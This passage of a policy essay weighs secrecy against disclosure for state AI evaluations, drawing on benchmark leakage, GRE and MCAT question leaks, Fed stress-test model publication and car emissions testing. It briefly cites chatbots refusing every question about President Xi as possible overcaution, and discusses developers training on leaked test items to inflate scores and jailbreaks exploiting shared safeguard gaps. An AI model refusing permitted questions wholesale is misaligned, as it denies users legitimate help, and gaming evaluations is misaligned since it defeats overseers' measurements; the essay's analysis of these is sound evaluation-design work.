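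The main changes were disclosure and reliance on the problems that OpenAI had not seen. Those problems let Epoch AI compare a model's scores on seen and unseen items, as in the earlier 200-item example. This comparison works only if the withheld set is big enough and the evaluator reports scores on it separately.

A state evaluator that accepts money, computing power or test items from a developer should say so before the first score, and say what the developer can see in return. Readers can then allow for the fact that one competitor has seen the problems. If they find out later, they may stop trusting all the results, including those of companies that had no access.

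### Proposals for supervised testing

Wohnig and colleagues argue that AI tests should work more like supervised exams. Their proposal, PeerBench, would keep its questions secret until the test begins and run every model in the same sealed environment, with signed records of all inputs and outputs. Any company, university or independent team could enter and would pay only for the computing. The organisers would disqualify a competitor after a proven leak.

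NIST already does much of this for face recognition. PeerBench's most useful addition is to replace a fixed share of the questions in each round. The organisers could publish the old questions for research but would never score new entries on them. This weakens the coin-toss attack. If half the questions change before the attacker submits its final sheet, what it has learned helps only on the remaining half, and its expected score falls from 60% to 55%. But the organisers would have to adjust for changes in difficulty to compare results from different rounds.

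PeerBench would spread control among many contributors, who would write questions, check each other's work and lose standing if they behaved badly. That would make it harder for one organisation to favour a developer in secret. But more people would know some of the questions, including people who may work for the companies under test. For questions about weapons or hacking, a government would need a much smaller group with security clearances.

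Wohnig and colleagues also warn that a test can be unfair because of how its creators choose the questions. They say the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, kept only questions that five particular models failed. That puts those five at a disadvantage against any newcomer. In an extreme case, two equally good models might each be able to solve half of a pool of questions, independently of each other. If the evaluator removes every question the first model solves, the first scores 0% and the second still scores 50%.

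State evaluators could easily make this mistake, because they need harder tasks as models improve and may find out which tasks are too easy by trying them on whichever model they have. They can avoid it by judging difficulty without any competitor's model, or by using every developer's models equally. They could also publish old tasks when they retire them, so that outsiders can check how fair the selection was. This would give developers good practice material for the next test, but they would all have the same material.

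## Stolen questions and published past papers in standardised exams

Exam bodies also have to keep questions secret while giving candidates a fair chance to prepare. The big American admissions exams reuse some questions, partly to save money and partly to compare this year's candidates with last year's. Anyone who has already seen a reused question has an advantage, so exam bodies try to control who sees which questions. New York State has made them publish many of the old ones.

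### Comparing candidates who took different papers

An exam body usually writes a large pool of questions and assembles several versions of the exam, called forms, from it. Some forms turn out harder than others, so the exam body adjusts the scores to make them comparable, which is called equating. One common method puts the same questions, called anchors, on two forms, such as one for spring and one for autumn. If the autumn candidates do as well on the anchors as the spring candidates did, the two groups are probably equally able, and any difference in their scores on the other questions comes from the forms.

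Suppose each form has 100 questions that count towards the score and 20 anchors that don't. The two groups are equally able, but the autumn form is five points harder. Now suppose a quarter of the autumn candidates get the anchors in advance and answer all 20 correctly.

| | Spring | Autumn, no leak | Autumn, anchors leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average on the 20 anchors | 12 (60%) | 12 (60%) | 14 (70%) |
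| Average on the 100 scored questions | 60 | 55 | 55 |
| Expected score on the spring form | | 60 | 70 |
| Points added to autumn scores | | 5 | 15 |

The leak makes the autumn candidates look ten points more able than they are, so the exam body concludes that their form was harder than it was and adds 15 points instead of five. Every autumn candidate, including the honest ones, gets ten points too many. The spring candidates fall ten points behind equally able competitors, although nobody in either group saw any scored questions in advance. The error is the share of candidates who saw the anchors multiplied by their gain on them, here 0.25 × 40 = 10 points.

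If only a few anchor questions leak, the exam body can spot them because candidates suddenly do much better on them than on the other anchors, but this check fails if all the anchors leak together.

The same thing could happen to CAISI's scale, which estimates model ability and task difficulty together. If one developer trained its model on the older tasks, the newer ones would look harder than they are, and a competitor's model that solved them would get too much credit.

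### Limiting how often a question appears

Leaks are harder to prevent in a computer-adaptive exam, which chooses each question based on the candidate's answers so far, giving harder questions after right answers and easier ones after wrong answers. Such an exam can be about half as long as a paper one, and candidates can take it on almost any day. But early candidates can tell later ones what they saw, and the computer tends to keep choosing the same questions. *Overexposure and underexposure of items in computerized adaptive testing* (2001) describes exams that show some questions very often and others almost never.

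Exam bodies can limit each question's exposure rate, the share of candidates who see it. *Controlling Item Exposure Rates in a Realistic Adaptive Testing Paradigm* (1993), a report from the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs several of these exams, discusses two ways to do this. The simpler one is to choose at random among several suitable questions. The other is the Sympson–Hetter method, named after the two researchers who proposed it in 1985. It gives each question a probability *k* of appearing once the computer has selected it:

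P(shown) = P(selected) × *k*

If the computer would select a question for 80% of candidates and the limit is 20%, *k* is 0.25. The computer then passes over the question three times out of four and tries the next best. This makes other questions more common, so the exam body simulates thousands of candidates, adjusts every *k* and repeats until no question exceeds the limit.

A question that stays under the limit overall can still appear too often among candidates of similar ability. A very hard question might reach only 10% of all candidates but nearly all of the strongest ones, who could then pass it to each other. *A New Method of Controlling Item Exposure in Computerized Adaptive Testing*, another ETS report, therefore sets a separate limit for each level of ability. In *Improving Item-Exposure Control in Adaptive Testing*, van der Linden and Choi refine a method that updates the probabilities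 automatically.

Exposure limits also restrict how many questions two candidates have in common. If a share *r*ᵢ of candidates sees question *i*, two randomly chosen candidates will both see it with probability *r*ᵢ². On average, the fraction of the exam they share is therefore

Σ*r*ᵢ² / Σ*r*ᵢ,

which can't be higher than the largest *r*ᵢ. With a 20% limit, a friend who took the exam last week can help with at most a fifth of the questions on average.

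The limits are much less effective against an organised group. If 18 people take the exam and each has a 20% chance of seeing a given question, the chance that at least one of them sees it is 1 − 0.8¹⁸, or 98%. A 5% limit would reduce this to 60%, but a 60-question exam would then need a pool of at least 1,200 questions, compared with at least 300 for a 20% limit.

### Kaplan memorises the GRE

In November 1993, ETS introduced an adaptive computer version of the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), which many American graduate schools use for admissions. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that the paper version ran four times a year with different questions each time, while the computer version ran almost every day. ETS's president, Nancy Cole, told the newspaper that ETS did not have "an infinite supply of questions".

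In the second half of 1994, Kaplan, a company that sells exam preparation courses, sent 22 employees to take the adaptive GRE and memorise questions. The fullest account is in *Educ. Testing Serv. v. Stanley H. Kaplan, Educ. Ctr., Ltd* (1997), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland. ETS used one pool of questions for almost a year and replaced it with a second in October, although it had told a New York State Senate committee in May that it used "many pools of questions simultaneously". About 18 of the employees took the exam after the October change, and Kaplan used their recollections to compile a list of about 200 questions then in use.

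Kaplan gave ETS the list in December. ETS thanked the company, suspended the computer exam for the last week of the year and offered it less often in 1995. It also began to rotate question pools, so that a candidate who had memorised one might get another, and sped up work on new pools.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the weakness was. A critic quoted in The Daily Pennsylvanian's *ETS postpones changes to GRE format until 1999* (1995) claimed that someone who took the exam twice in six months would know half the questions. ETS said there was "no chance" that students could have cheated by memorising questions. But according to FairTest's *ETS and Test Cheating*, Cole later admitted under oath that one or two good memorisers could have given a later candidate a substantial advantage. FairTest campaigns against the misuse of standardised exams, but it was drawing on court documents,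 which also showed that ETS's own test developers had worried about organised memorising a year before the launch.

### The lawsuit

ETS sued Kaplan within weeks, mainly for copyright infringement. In 1997 the judge dismissed ETS's claims of breach of contract, fraud and unlawful access to stored communications, but left the copyright claim for a trial. He thought Kaplan would clearly have done nothing wrong if it had simply told ETS about the problem. But Kaplan had also hired a public relations firm, written to the deans of more than 80 universities and colleges, and exaggerated how easily an ordinary student could have exploited the problem.

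Kaplan settled ETS's lawsuit by paying $150,000 and promising not to memorise and reproduce its questions again, as Viadero (1998) reported in *ETS Settles Lawsuit Against Kaplan Over Alleged Misuse of Test Questions*. The case never reached a jury, which might have concluded that Kaplan wanted to discredit the adaptive exam until it had a better course to sell for it, or equally that Kaplan had done the public a service and was entitled to say so.

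Kaplan had a commercial motive, but it found a real flaw that ETS staff had predicted and ETS had failed to fix. A state evaluator should publish rules for reporting leaks before anyone finds one. The rules could protect people who report privately and give the evaluator time to respond, provided those people don't use the test items for their own models or courses.

### The return to paper in 2002

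Eight years later, candidates in Asia memorised GRE questions, as Kaplan's employees had, but published them, with answers, on Chinese and Korean websites. The Dartmouth's *Cheating scandal rocks GRE, ETS* (2002) reported that average verbal scores rose by 100 points in China and 50 in Korea, on a scale from 200 to 800.

ETS compared score changes in more than 40 countries and found suspicious rises only where candidates used these sites. This is better evidence than a rise in one country, because an easier exam would have raised scores everywhere. Government Technology reported that verbal scores jumped but quantitative and analytical scores did not. Better students or better teaching would probably have improved more than one part of the exam.

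The figures also suggest that many candidates used the leaked questions. If half of the Chinese candidates did, they would have had to gain an average of 200 points each to raise the national average by 100. If a quarter did, they would have had to gain 400, which is hard to believe on a 600-point scale. One Chinese graduate told the South China Morning Post, in *Students angry at US test changes*, that the percentage of cheats was "not especially big". That is hard to reconcile with such a large rise, although the averages can't show who cheated.

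From October 2002, ETS suspended the computer-based GRE in mainland China, Hong Kong, Taiwan and South Korea. Candidates there could take a paper version on two dates, in November and March. In a press release reproduced in CERNET's *中国GRE考试转为笔试及考试暂停通知* (2002), ETS promised to retire each paper form after one use. The change affected about 55,000 candidates a year. Universities had already stopped trusting honest candidates' scores, and these candidates now had fewer chances to take the exam than candidates elsewhere. ETS kept the computer exam in other countries, where anyone who read Chinese or Korean could still use the websites.

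Keeping an exam on paper does not protect it if the exam body reuses the forms. In 2013, when the SAT, the main American university entrance exam, was still on paper, an internal presentation described half of the forms in stock as "compromised", according to a Reuters investigation summarised by Education Week (2016). The College Board, which owns the SAT, has since moved it to computers and varies the questions between students. But The New York Times' *Students Are Finding New Ways to Cheat on the SAT* (2026) reported that what appear to be recent questions are again for sale online.

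Where candidates sit the exam also matters. The LSAT, the American law school admission test, returned to test centres in August 2026 after a cheating scandal involving remote candidates in mainland China, according to the ABA Journal's *LSAT moves to in-person testing in August after China cheating scandal*. About 40% of candidates took the test remotely, but they accounted for most of the scores that LSAC, the exam's organiser, held back for checks. Testing a model through its developer's API is similar to letting a candidate take the exam at home.

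### New York's disclosure law

In 1979 New York passed a law requiring exam bodies to give the state, within 30 days of releasing results, the questions that counted towards the score, the answers and the rules for calculating scores. These became public records. Candidates could also get a copy of the questions and their own marked answers.

Supporters argued that publication would let candidates learn from their mistakes and challenge wrong or biased answers (Education Week, 1990). Publication also reduces the advantage of people with access to stolen questions or an expensive course. The exam bodies lobbied against the law, but after it passed, several, including the College Board, decided to publish questions nationwide.

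The exam bodies objected mainly that they couldn't reuse a question after publishing it. New questions cost money, particularly for adaptive exams, which need large pools. Education Week's *The Test No One Needs* (1995), an opinion article, put the cost of the adaptive GRE at roughly double that of the paper version. The exam bodies also responded to the law by offering fewer dates in New York than elsewhere, because each new form there meant publishing more questions. They described this in a later lawsuit, *College Entrance Examination Bd. v. Pataki* (1995), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of New York. New York's candidates therefore got more information about their results but fewer chances to take the exams.

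### The medical colleges go to court

The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) never complied with New York's law. It owns the Medical College Admission Test (MCAT), which nearly every American medical school requires. In 1979 it sued the state, arguing that the law violated its copyright. A judge blocked the state from enforcing the law against the AAMC during the case, which lasted more than a decade.

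The AAMC often reused MCAT questions and insisted that it could never reuse a published one. In *Association of American Medical Colleges v. Carey* (1990), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of New York recorded that the parties also disputed whether the supply of good science questions was limited and how far publication would harm the AAMC's ability to equate one exam with another. New York pointed out that the SAT and LSAT had complied with its disclosure law without serious damage to their quality.

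The state's expert, Walter Haney of Boston College, argued that publishing more questions could make them safe to reuse. A candidate can memorise 200 published questions but probably not many thousands. Haney cited a study of the Test of English as a Foreign Language (TOEFL), which predicted that the effect of publication would become negligible as more old exams became available. John Katzman, founder of the exam preparation company Princeton Review, made a similar proposal for the GRE in 1994. According to a prediction recorded by Elon University, he suggested that computers choose from a bank of 10,000 questions, including all those already published.

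The district judge found Haney's evidence equivocal and ruled for the AAMC. In 1991 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit overturned that decision in *Association of American Medical Colleges v. Cuomo*. It agreed that the MCAT's secrecy and the amount of material the state wanted favoured the AAMC. But it said New York had a good public purpose and no plan to compete with the exam, and that only a trial could establish how much harm publication would do. The court also thought the AAMC could reasonably be required to adapt its methods somewhat. It sent the case back without deciding whether the law was valid, and the state still couldn't enforce the law against the AAMC in the meantime.

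The law later required only partial disclosure. The New York State Senate's *Disclosure of test contents*, which gives the current text, requires the AAMC to file one MCAT form every four years. If the College Board offers seven or more regular SAT dates in New York in a year, it must disclose four forms. It can keep the others secret, but it must tell candidates in advance which dates will have undisclosed forms.

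A similar arrangement began in July 1995, when the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of New York, in *College Entrance Examination Board v. Pataki*, required disclosure of some SAT, GRE and TOEFL forms and allowed the rest to be withheld, with notice to candidates. For computer exams, the legislature required exam bodies to file, by September 1996, the whole question pool they were using on 1 December 1994. For the GRE, this was the pool Kaplan's employees had memorised, and everyone could now study it.

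### What practice and stolen questions are worth

Official practice material probably helps candidates much less than stolen questions do. The College Board offers seven free full-length digital SAT practice exams and says that students who complete at least one score 25 points higher on average than those who don't, a difference of about 2% of the test's 1,200-point range. Even this may overstate the benefit, because students who complete a practice exam are probably already more motivated, and the College Board mentions no adjustment for this. A fair test would give the practice exams to a randomly chosen group and compare its scores with everyone else's.

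China's 100-point rise in GRE verbal scores was about 17% of the score range, averaged over all candidates, whether or not they cheated. The two exams and the two kinds of evidence are too different for an exact comparison, but the gap is large. It supports keeping live questions secret while publishing the syllabus and retired papers to everyone, so that candidates can get used to the format and find their weak subjects without buying stolen questions.

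Publication can also repair some of the damage from a leak. The AAMC offered a leaked MCAT form to all applicants as a practice exam. Anyone who already had the form lost their advantage, and the AAMC gave up little because it could no longer trust that form. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, a coaching company called Multiprep had earlier used copied MCAT questions for its own students, which a court thought could destroy the exam's accuracy.

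A state evaluator could do the same with a leaked test set, unless the items were dangerous. It could also follow New York in giving full feedback on retired questions, so that developers could challenge scoring mistakes. New York also requires exam bodies to keep a file of complaints about published questions, with their replies, and to show it to anyone who asks. A similar file would let a developer see whether the evaluator had corrected an error for a competitor.

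### How AI tests differ

A developer can train a model on 10,000 questions in a short time, and every copy of the model will then benefit. The argument for publishing more questions than anyone can memorise therefore doesn't work for AI.

Exam bodies also have far more candidates. ETS could find the 2002 leak by comparing average scores across countries, but a state evaluator may have only five developers to compare. If one of them suddenly does much better, it may have seen the test items or built a better model.

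Because there are few developers, an evaluator can keep an exact record of which ones have seen each item. Exam bodies limit how many candidates see a question because candidates talk to each other. Rival developers have less reason to share, so whether the same developer gets an item twice matters more than how many developers see it. An evaluator could reuse an item with a different developer, as long as no contractor or former employee had taken it from one to the other.

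Replacing questions is also relatively cheap for an exam body. Hundreds of thousands of candidates pay to take the GRE each year, so a new question costs little per candidate. A realistic hacking test like The Last Ones takes far more work to build than an exam question, and far fewer models will take it, so an evaluator can't easily discard it after one use.

Leakage through repeated scores is a bigger risk in AI tests than in exams, because a developer can retrain a model overnight and submit it as a new candidate, while a student who fails usually has to study for weeks before trying again.

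Equating is easier with AI models because they can be copied. An evaluator can save an old model and run it on both the old test and the new one. Unlike a student, the saved model learns nothing from the first test, so any difference in its scores beyond chance must come from the tests. An evaluator running several open-weight models on its own computers could compare the tests without reusing questions or showing a developer anything. It would need to choose models that hadn't trained on the old test and replace them as tasks got harder, since a model that fails both tests completely can't be used to tell which is harder.

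## Whether banks should see the model used in their stress tests

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, regularly tests large American banks by estimating how much each would lose in a hypothetical severe recession. It makes these estimates with its own models, which are sets of equations for predicting losses. Banks have long known what the recession would look like, but until October 2025 the Fed published only partial descriptions of the equations. Banks, economists and Fed officials have disagreed for years about whether it should publish them in full.

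### How the test sets a bank's capital

Congress required the stress test after the financial crisis of 2007–09. It covers banks with at least $100 billion in assets, and the largest take it every year. In 2026 it covered 32 banks. In that year's imaginary recession, unemployment rose to 10%, house prices fell by about 30% and commercial property prices fell by 39%, according to RegReport's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026).

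The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), its proposal for reforming the test, describes the calculation:

1. Each bank reports its loans, securities and other assets as they stood on a fixed date.
2. The Fed puts these data and the recession scenario into 21 models, which project the bank's income and losses over nine quarters.
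3. It calculates the bank's capital ratio in each quarter. This is roughly the shareholders' money divided by the bank's assets, with riskier assets counting for more.
4. It takes the fall from the starting ratio to the lowest one and adds a year of planned dividends. The total informs the bank's stress capital buffer, which it must hold on top of the minimum for all banks.

Suppose a bank's capital ratio falls from 12% to 9.4% in the imaginary recession, and the bank plans dividends worth 0.6% of its risk-weighted assets. Its buffer is 2.6% + 0.6%, or 3.2%. If it has $500 billion of risk-weighted assets, the buffer is $16 billion. Each additional tenth of a percentage point ties up another $500 million that the bank might prefer to pay to its shareholders, so it has a strong interest in how the models work.

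### What banks learn, and when

The Fed can disclose the scenario, the models and the results separately, and it releases them at different times.

| | Before the reforms | Proposed in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Final version by 15 February | Draft by 15 October of the previous year, with at least 30 days for comments; final version by 15 February |
| Models | Their structure and main variables | All equations and coefficients by 15 May; comments on major changes before the Fed uses them |
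| Results | Published for each bank in June | Published by 30 June, with extra private detail for each bank about itself |

The Fed then uses the results to set each bank's capital requirement. It announced the latest requirements in August 2025 (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). A bank has 15 days after receiving its preliminary buffer to ask the Fed to reconsider it, and Goldman Sachs won such an appeal in 2024.

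A bank that knew the scenario before the Fed measured its assets could briefly sell those that would do badly in it. The Fed used to prevent this by measuring each bank's assets on 31 December and releasing the scenario afterwards. A draft scenario in October would have come before that date, so the Fed proposed measuring assets on 30 September instead, but the data would be three months older.

The Fed also tests banks with large trading businesses against a hypothetical market crash, using the positions they hold on a single day. It picks a different day each year and tells the banks only after that day has passed. Under the proposal, the Fed could choose any day within a one-year period, up from five months.

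These dates protect the scenario much better than they protect the models. The Fed would publish the equations after measuring that year's assets, but most of the equations would stay the same the next year, so a bank could use this year's equations to choose next year's loans.

Publishing stress test results, as distinct from the model, can stop banks from sharing risks with each other, according to Goldstein and Leitner's *Stress Tests and Information Disclosure*. Two banks that don't know which of them is weaker may both gain by agreeing to share losses, but the stronger one has less reason to agree once it has seen the results. Some disclosure may still be necessary if banks would otherwise distrust each other too much to make a deal.

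### Leitner and Williams's argument

Daniel Tarullo, then a Fed governor, made the usual case for secrecy in 2016, warning that full disclosure "would permit firms to game the system". In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, Leitner and Williams (2023) accept that firms would do this but argue that secrecy also has a drawback.

In their theory, a regulator decides how much of its model to reveal and how hard to make the test, and a bank decides what to invest in. The bank may want to take more risk than is good for the public, and a shortage of capital is costly. The regulator is unsure about some of the bank's characteristics.

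If the regulator reveals its model, the bank can choose assets whose risk the model underestimates and pass the test without being any safer. If the regulator keeps the model secret, the bank can't choose assets this way, but it also can't tell whether a worthwhile loan would make it fail, so it may decide not to lend. The regulator can reduce this fear by making the test easier, but then a bank with too little capital is more likely to pass.

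Secrecy is not always best, even if the regulator can choose the test's difficulty. Leitner and Williams found that some disclosure may be better if banks have a high appetite for risk or if capital shortages aren't very harmful. Although risk-seeking banks seem the most likely to abuse the model, those with enough appetite for risk may gamble even without seeing it, in which case secrecy achieves little. Gaming the test also does less harm when capital shortages are less harmful.

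Leitner and Williams (2017), in an early version of the paper, also found that the regulator should reveal its model if it is sufficiently uncertain about the banks. One likely reason is that a test easy enough to reassure a cautious bank would be too easy for a reckless one. The case for secrecy is stronger if capital shortages would be very harmful and the regulator knows the banks well enough to set the right difficulty.

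#### An illustration with invented numbers

These figures are invented to illustrate the trade-off and don't come from the paper. A bank is considering sound loans that would benefit the public by $20 million. The bank would gain $10 million if it made the loans and passed the test, but lose $40 million if they caused it to fail. Without seeing the model, it thinks the chance of failing is 25%. Its expected loss from lending is 0.25 × 40 − 0.75 × 10, or $2.5 million, so it doesn't lend. It would lend only if the chance of failing were below 20%.

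If the regulator publishes the model, the bank can check the loans in advance and make them in the 75% of cases where it would pass. The expected benefit to the public is $15 million. But the bank can also look for risky assets that the model treats as safe, which might cost the public $12 million on average.

The regulator could instead keep the model secret and make the test easier, reducing the chance of failure to 10%. The bank would then expect to gain $5 million and would always lend. The public would get the full $20 million benefit, but weaker banks would also pass, at a cost of perhaps $9 million.

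| Policy | Benefit of loans | Other cost to the public | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret model, hard test | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Published model, hard test | $15 million | $12 million | $3 million |
| Secret model, easier test | $20 million | $9 million | $11 million |

With these numbers, the easier secret test is the best of the three options. If letting weaker banks pass cost $18 million, publishing the model would be slightly better. If gaming cost more than $15 million, publishing the model would be worse than changing nothing.

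The regulator might do better still by revealing only part of the model. If it told the bank only whether these particular loans would pass, the public would get the $15 million without the bank gaming the test. Leitner and Williams found that partial disclosure can be the best policy, sometimes as a simple cutoff. In practice, though, banks would want an answer about every kind of asset, and enough answers would reveal the model, just as repeated leaderboard scores reveal the test answers.

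### Whether banks adjust to the tests

The Fed's proposal cites research on both dangers in this theory. It warns that banks may game the tests by choosing to "window dress", or temporarily cut back on whatever the models penalize, and cites a 2020 study by Marcia Cornett and colleagues of how banks behave around the tests. For the danger that banks become more alike, it cites a 2019 Boston Fed paper by Falk Bräuning and José Fillat on how the tests affect the similarity of large banks' portfolios.

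Both studies came out before the Fed published its full equations, so any adjustment they detected must have been based on the scenarios, past results and partial descriptions of the models. Secrecy evidently doesn't remove the incentive to adjust, but the studies can't show how much more gaming full publication would cause.

In a 2020 post, also called *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, Leitner and Williams cited research showing that banks lend less when they are uncertain about regulation. This is some evidence that keeping the model secret could reduce lending, although uncertainty about a new law may affect banks differently from uncertainty about an equation in an annual test.

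Disclosure could also restrain banks by helping investors notice the risks banks take. Stress test results do tend to move banks' share prices. But the Fed acknowledges other research on the European Union's tests that attributes banks' reduced risk-taking more to closer attention from supervisors than to disclosure.

Big banks returned a record amount to their shareholders after all of them passed the 2026 test. The payouts don't show that the banks had gamed it, since the Fed had already decided that the results would not change their capital buffers. The banks may have had more capital than they needed.

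### The lawsuit and the new rules

On 23 December 2024 the Fed announced that it would propose making its stress test more transparent. Industry groups representing JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and other banks sued the Fed before the end of the month, demanding more information and a greater say in the rules, according to 鲍 in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*. American agencies normally have to publish a draft rule, invite comments and respond to them. The Fed's models greatly affected how much capital banks needed, but banks had no such chance to comment on them.

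Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, sympathised with the complaint. She said she was disappointed that the Fed had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable", as quoted in FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*.

In October 2025 the Fed published the equations, the reasons for its choices and the alternatives it had considered. It proposed to invite comments before making any major change to a model. A change would be major if it moved any bank's projected capital ratio by at least 0.2 percentage points, or moved the banks' ratios by at least 0.1 points on average. For the bank in the earlier example, 0.2 points is worth $1 billion. The Fed could still make smaller changes, or update a model with new data, without inviting comments.

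The Fed also proposed changes to the models. It estimated that these changes, together with a revised market crash scenario, would have reduced buffers in the 2024 and 2025 tests by about 0.23 percentage points on average, or about 2.2% of the capital that banks were required to hold. Someone could therefore support publishing the models but oppose the changes.

In February 2026 the Fed finalized that year's scenario but kept banks' existing capital buffers until 2027 so that it could first consider comments on the models (Federal Reserve, 2026). The banks' trade associations had sent it a letter about the draft scenario (SIFMA, 2026). Anyone can comment, but the companies taking the test have the strongest reason to do so.

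In the June test, banks' combined capital fell by less than in any test since 2020, but because of the delay, the results didn't change their buffers, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*. Each bank kept its old buffer, whether it had become riskier or safer since the last calculation.

The Fed adopted the final rules on 30 September by six votes to one (Campbell, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, 2026). They largely follow the proposal. The Fed will invite comments each year on its scenarios and on major changes to its models. Banks with large trading businesses will face two imaginary market crashes instead of one, and the Fed will count the larger loss.

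From 2028 the Fed will also average each bank's two latest results. If *xₜ* is the result in year *t*, the average will change from one year to the next by

(*xₜ* + *xₜ*₋₁)/2 − (*xₜ*₋₁ + *xₜ*₋₂)/2 = (*xₜ* − *xₜ*₋₂)/2.

If results vary independently from year to year, averaging them over two years halves the typical change, which matches the Fed's estimate that the reforms will halve the volatility of capital requirements. Averaging does little to discourage gaming, because a bank that lowers its result by 0.4 points in one year still gets a reduction of 0.2 points in each of two years.

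### The case for publishing the models

A bank that can't see the Fed's model has trouble showing that the model is wrong. It may know that its credit card losses have been lower than the Fed predicts, but not whether the Fed made a mistake or had a good reason to expect worse. Publishing the model makes the right to appeal more useful, though the bank still has only 15 days to use it.

Publishing the full model also puts banks on a more equal footing. When the Fed published only part of its method, a bank that could afford to hire former Fed economists might have been able to work out more of the rest than its competitors could. The Fed argues that full publication gives everyone the same access and makes it easier to trust that neither banks nor supervisors have arranged a particular result.

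Disclosure also lets outsiders find mistakes in the models. Kupiec, in *A regulatory stress test to-do list*, objected that secrecy prevented anyone from independently checking the accuracy of regulators' models. He used data from the 2008 crisis to show that inaccurate models could lead to costly decisions about how banks use their money. An inaccurate model can also be unfair, because the same mistake affects a bank that lends mostly for mortgages differently from one that lends mostly to businesses.

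The Fed's proposed rule for private feedback deals with fairness more directly. The Fed could tell a bank more about its own results than it tells the public, provided it gives the other tested banks similar information about theirs. Each bank could learn where its losses came from without seeing its competitors' confidential details.

### The dissent

Michael Barr, a Fed governor, cast the only vote against the final rules. In an October statement (Federal Reserve, 2025), he argued that the new limits on scenarios would make the test easier to game and less useful for investigating unusual risks. He also expected banks to put less effort into managing their own risks and more into doing well on the Fed's equations.

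If all the banks rely on one model, its mistakes can spread through the whole system. Suppose the model underestimates the risk of lending to hotels. Any bank can reduce its required capital by making more hotel loans, so many of them may do it. When hotels get into trouble, those banks all lose money at once. The Fed calls this a "model monoculture" and listed it among the drawbacks of its own proposal. Banks that rely on different models are less likely to make the same mistake at the same time.

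Comment periods could also stop the Fed from correcting a model quickly. During the Covid pandemic, hotels were so empty that its commercial property model projected unreasonable losses, and the Fed adjusted it in the middle of a test. Under the proposal, the Fed would have to invite comments before making any adjustment large enough to count as major. Barr said in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (2026) that the decision to freeze buffers showed the test was already stagnating.

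The failure of stress tests for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the mortgage companies that the US government rescued in 2008, supports his concern about outdated models. The Fed's proposal cites a 2015 Boston Fed paper on this failure as an example of how an outdated model loses its value.

Randal Quarles, the Fed's vice chair for supervision in 2018, accepted that some banks would make deals just to improve their stress test results. He thought the Fed could guard against this by watching for changes in their portfolios during its regular examinations, according to GARP (2026), an association of risk managers. Large banks send the Fed detailed data every month and quarter, which helps it spot such changes. But examiners would have to recognise when an asset was riskier than the Fed's own model predicted.

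Barr suggested instead that the Fed stop tying capital requirements to the test results (Bloomberg Government's *Fed’s Barr Offers Alternative Reforms to Big-Bank Stress Test*, 2025). Christopher Appel of Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, made a similar argument after the final vote. The Fed could then change its models freely and use the test to look for weaknesses. Banks would also have a weaker claim to see the equations, because a bad result would no longer automatically cost them money. But the Fed would still need another way to set capital requirements, and banks would want to know how that worked.

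Publishing the models is easier to justify while they determine legal requirements, but the Fed should be able to correct an obvious fault immediately and invite comments afterwards. It could also run a second, unpublished set of models that it doesn't use to set capital requirements. If a bank looked much safer on the published models than on the unpublished ones, examiners could check that bank for gaming.

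### What applies to AI tests

The Fed's decision is not a good precedent for publishing AI test items. To exploit an equation in the stress-test model, a bank has to buy or sell assets, which costs money and shows up in its reports. An AI developer that has the test items can train on them cheaply, and a higher score may be the only sign the evaluator sees.

The stress-test equations are more like a marking scheme than test questions. An AI evaluator could publish its marking scheme and keep the questions secret. That would be more than the US government has disclosed about its framework for reviewing AI models.

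Secrecy about tests can make both banks and AI developers too cautious. The Chinese companies whose chatbots refused every question about President Xi may be an example.

Several of the Fed's procedures would also work for AI:

- **Fixing the model first.** An evaluator could record a hash of a model before telling its developer anything about the test, then check that it was testing the same version. As with the Fed's equations, the developer could still use what it learned when building its next model.
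- **Equal private feedback.** Evaluators could adopt the Fed's rule of giving each company similar information about its own results.
- **Cautious assumptions about missing data.** If a bank's data on some of its loans are too poor to use, the Fed assigns them a high loss rate, such as one worse than 90% of the projections for other banks. A state evaluator could likewise assume that a model has a dangerous ability if its developer doesn't provide the access needed to test for it. The developer would then have nothing to gain by withholding access.

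Safeguard tests carry a danger similar to that of banks all relying on one stress-test model. If all developers train their safeguards against the same published attacks, the safeguards may have the same gaps, and one new jailbreak could work on several companies' models. Evaluators would be more likely to find these gaps if they each used different attacks and kept some secret.

Other parts of the argument depend on how capital rules work. The Fed can turn a bank's result into a slightly larger or smaller capital buffer, whereas a government's decision about restricting an AI model is often closer to yes or no. Averaging two years of results makes sense for a bank whose business changes slowly, but it would be of little use for a new AI model that can do things its predecessor couldn't. A long comment period is also less practical when developers release new models every few months.

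The banks' due process argument is strongest where a test has legal consequences. It therefore applies much more to an AI developer that the European Union might fine, or that the US government has ordered to restrict its model, than to one that takes a voluntary test with no pass mark.

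## Cars designed for known emissions and crash tests

Carmakers have long known what their official tests involve. European rules fixed the speeds a car had to drive in the emissions laboratory, and American crash testers publish the speed of the crash and the part of the car that will hit the barrier. Engineers designed cars to do well on both tests. Designing for the crash test made cars safer, though at first mainly for the driver, but much of the fuel saving measured in the laboratory did not occur on the road.

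### A fixed laboratory cycle

Before September 2017, new car models in the European Union went through an emissions test called the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC). In a laboratory, a driver ran the car on rollers through a set pattern of speeds while instruments measured its exhaust. The pattern was the same for every car, so the results were repeatable and easy to compare. The test had not changed since the 1990s, so manufacturers had plenty of time to learn it.

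The rules also allowed what the industry calls flexibilities. For example, manufacturers supplied the figures used to set the resistance of the test rollers, which imitated air resistance and friction. Independent testers measured higher resistance than the manufacturers had reported. The laboratory also ran cars with the air conditioning off. Stop-start systems, which switch the engine off when the car is stationary, saved more fuel on the test cycle than in ordinary driving.

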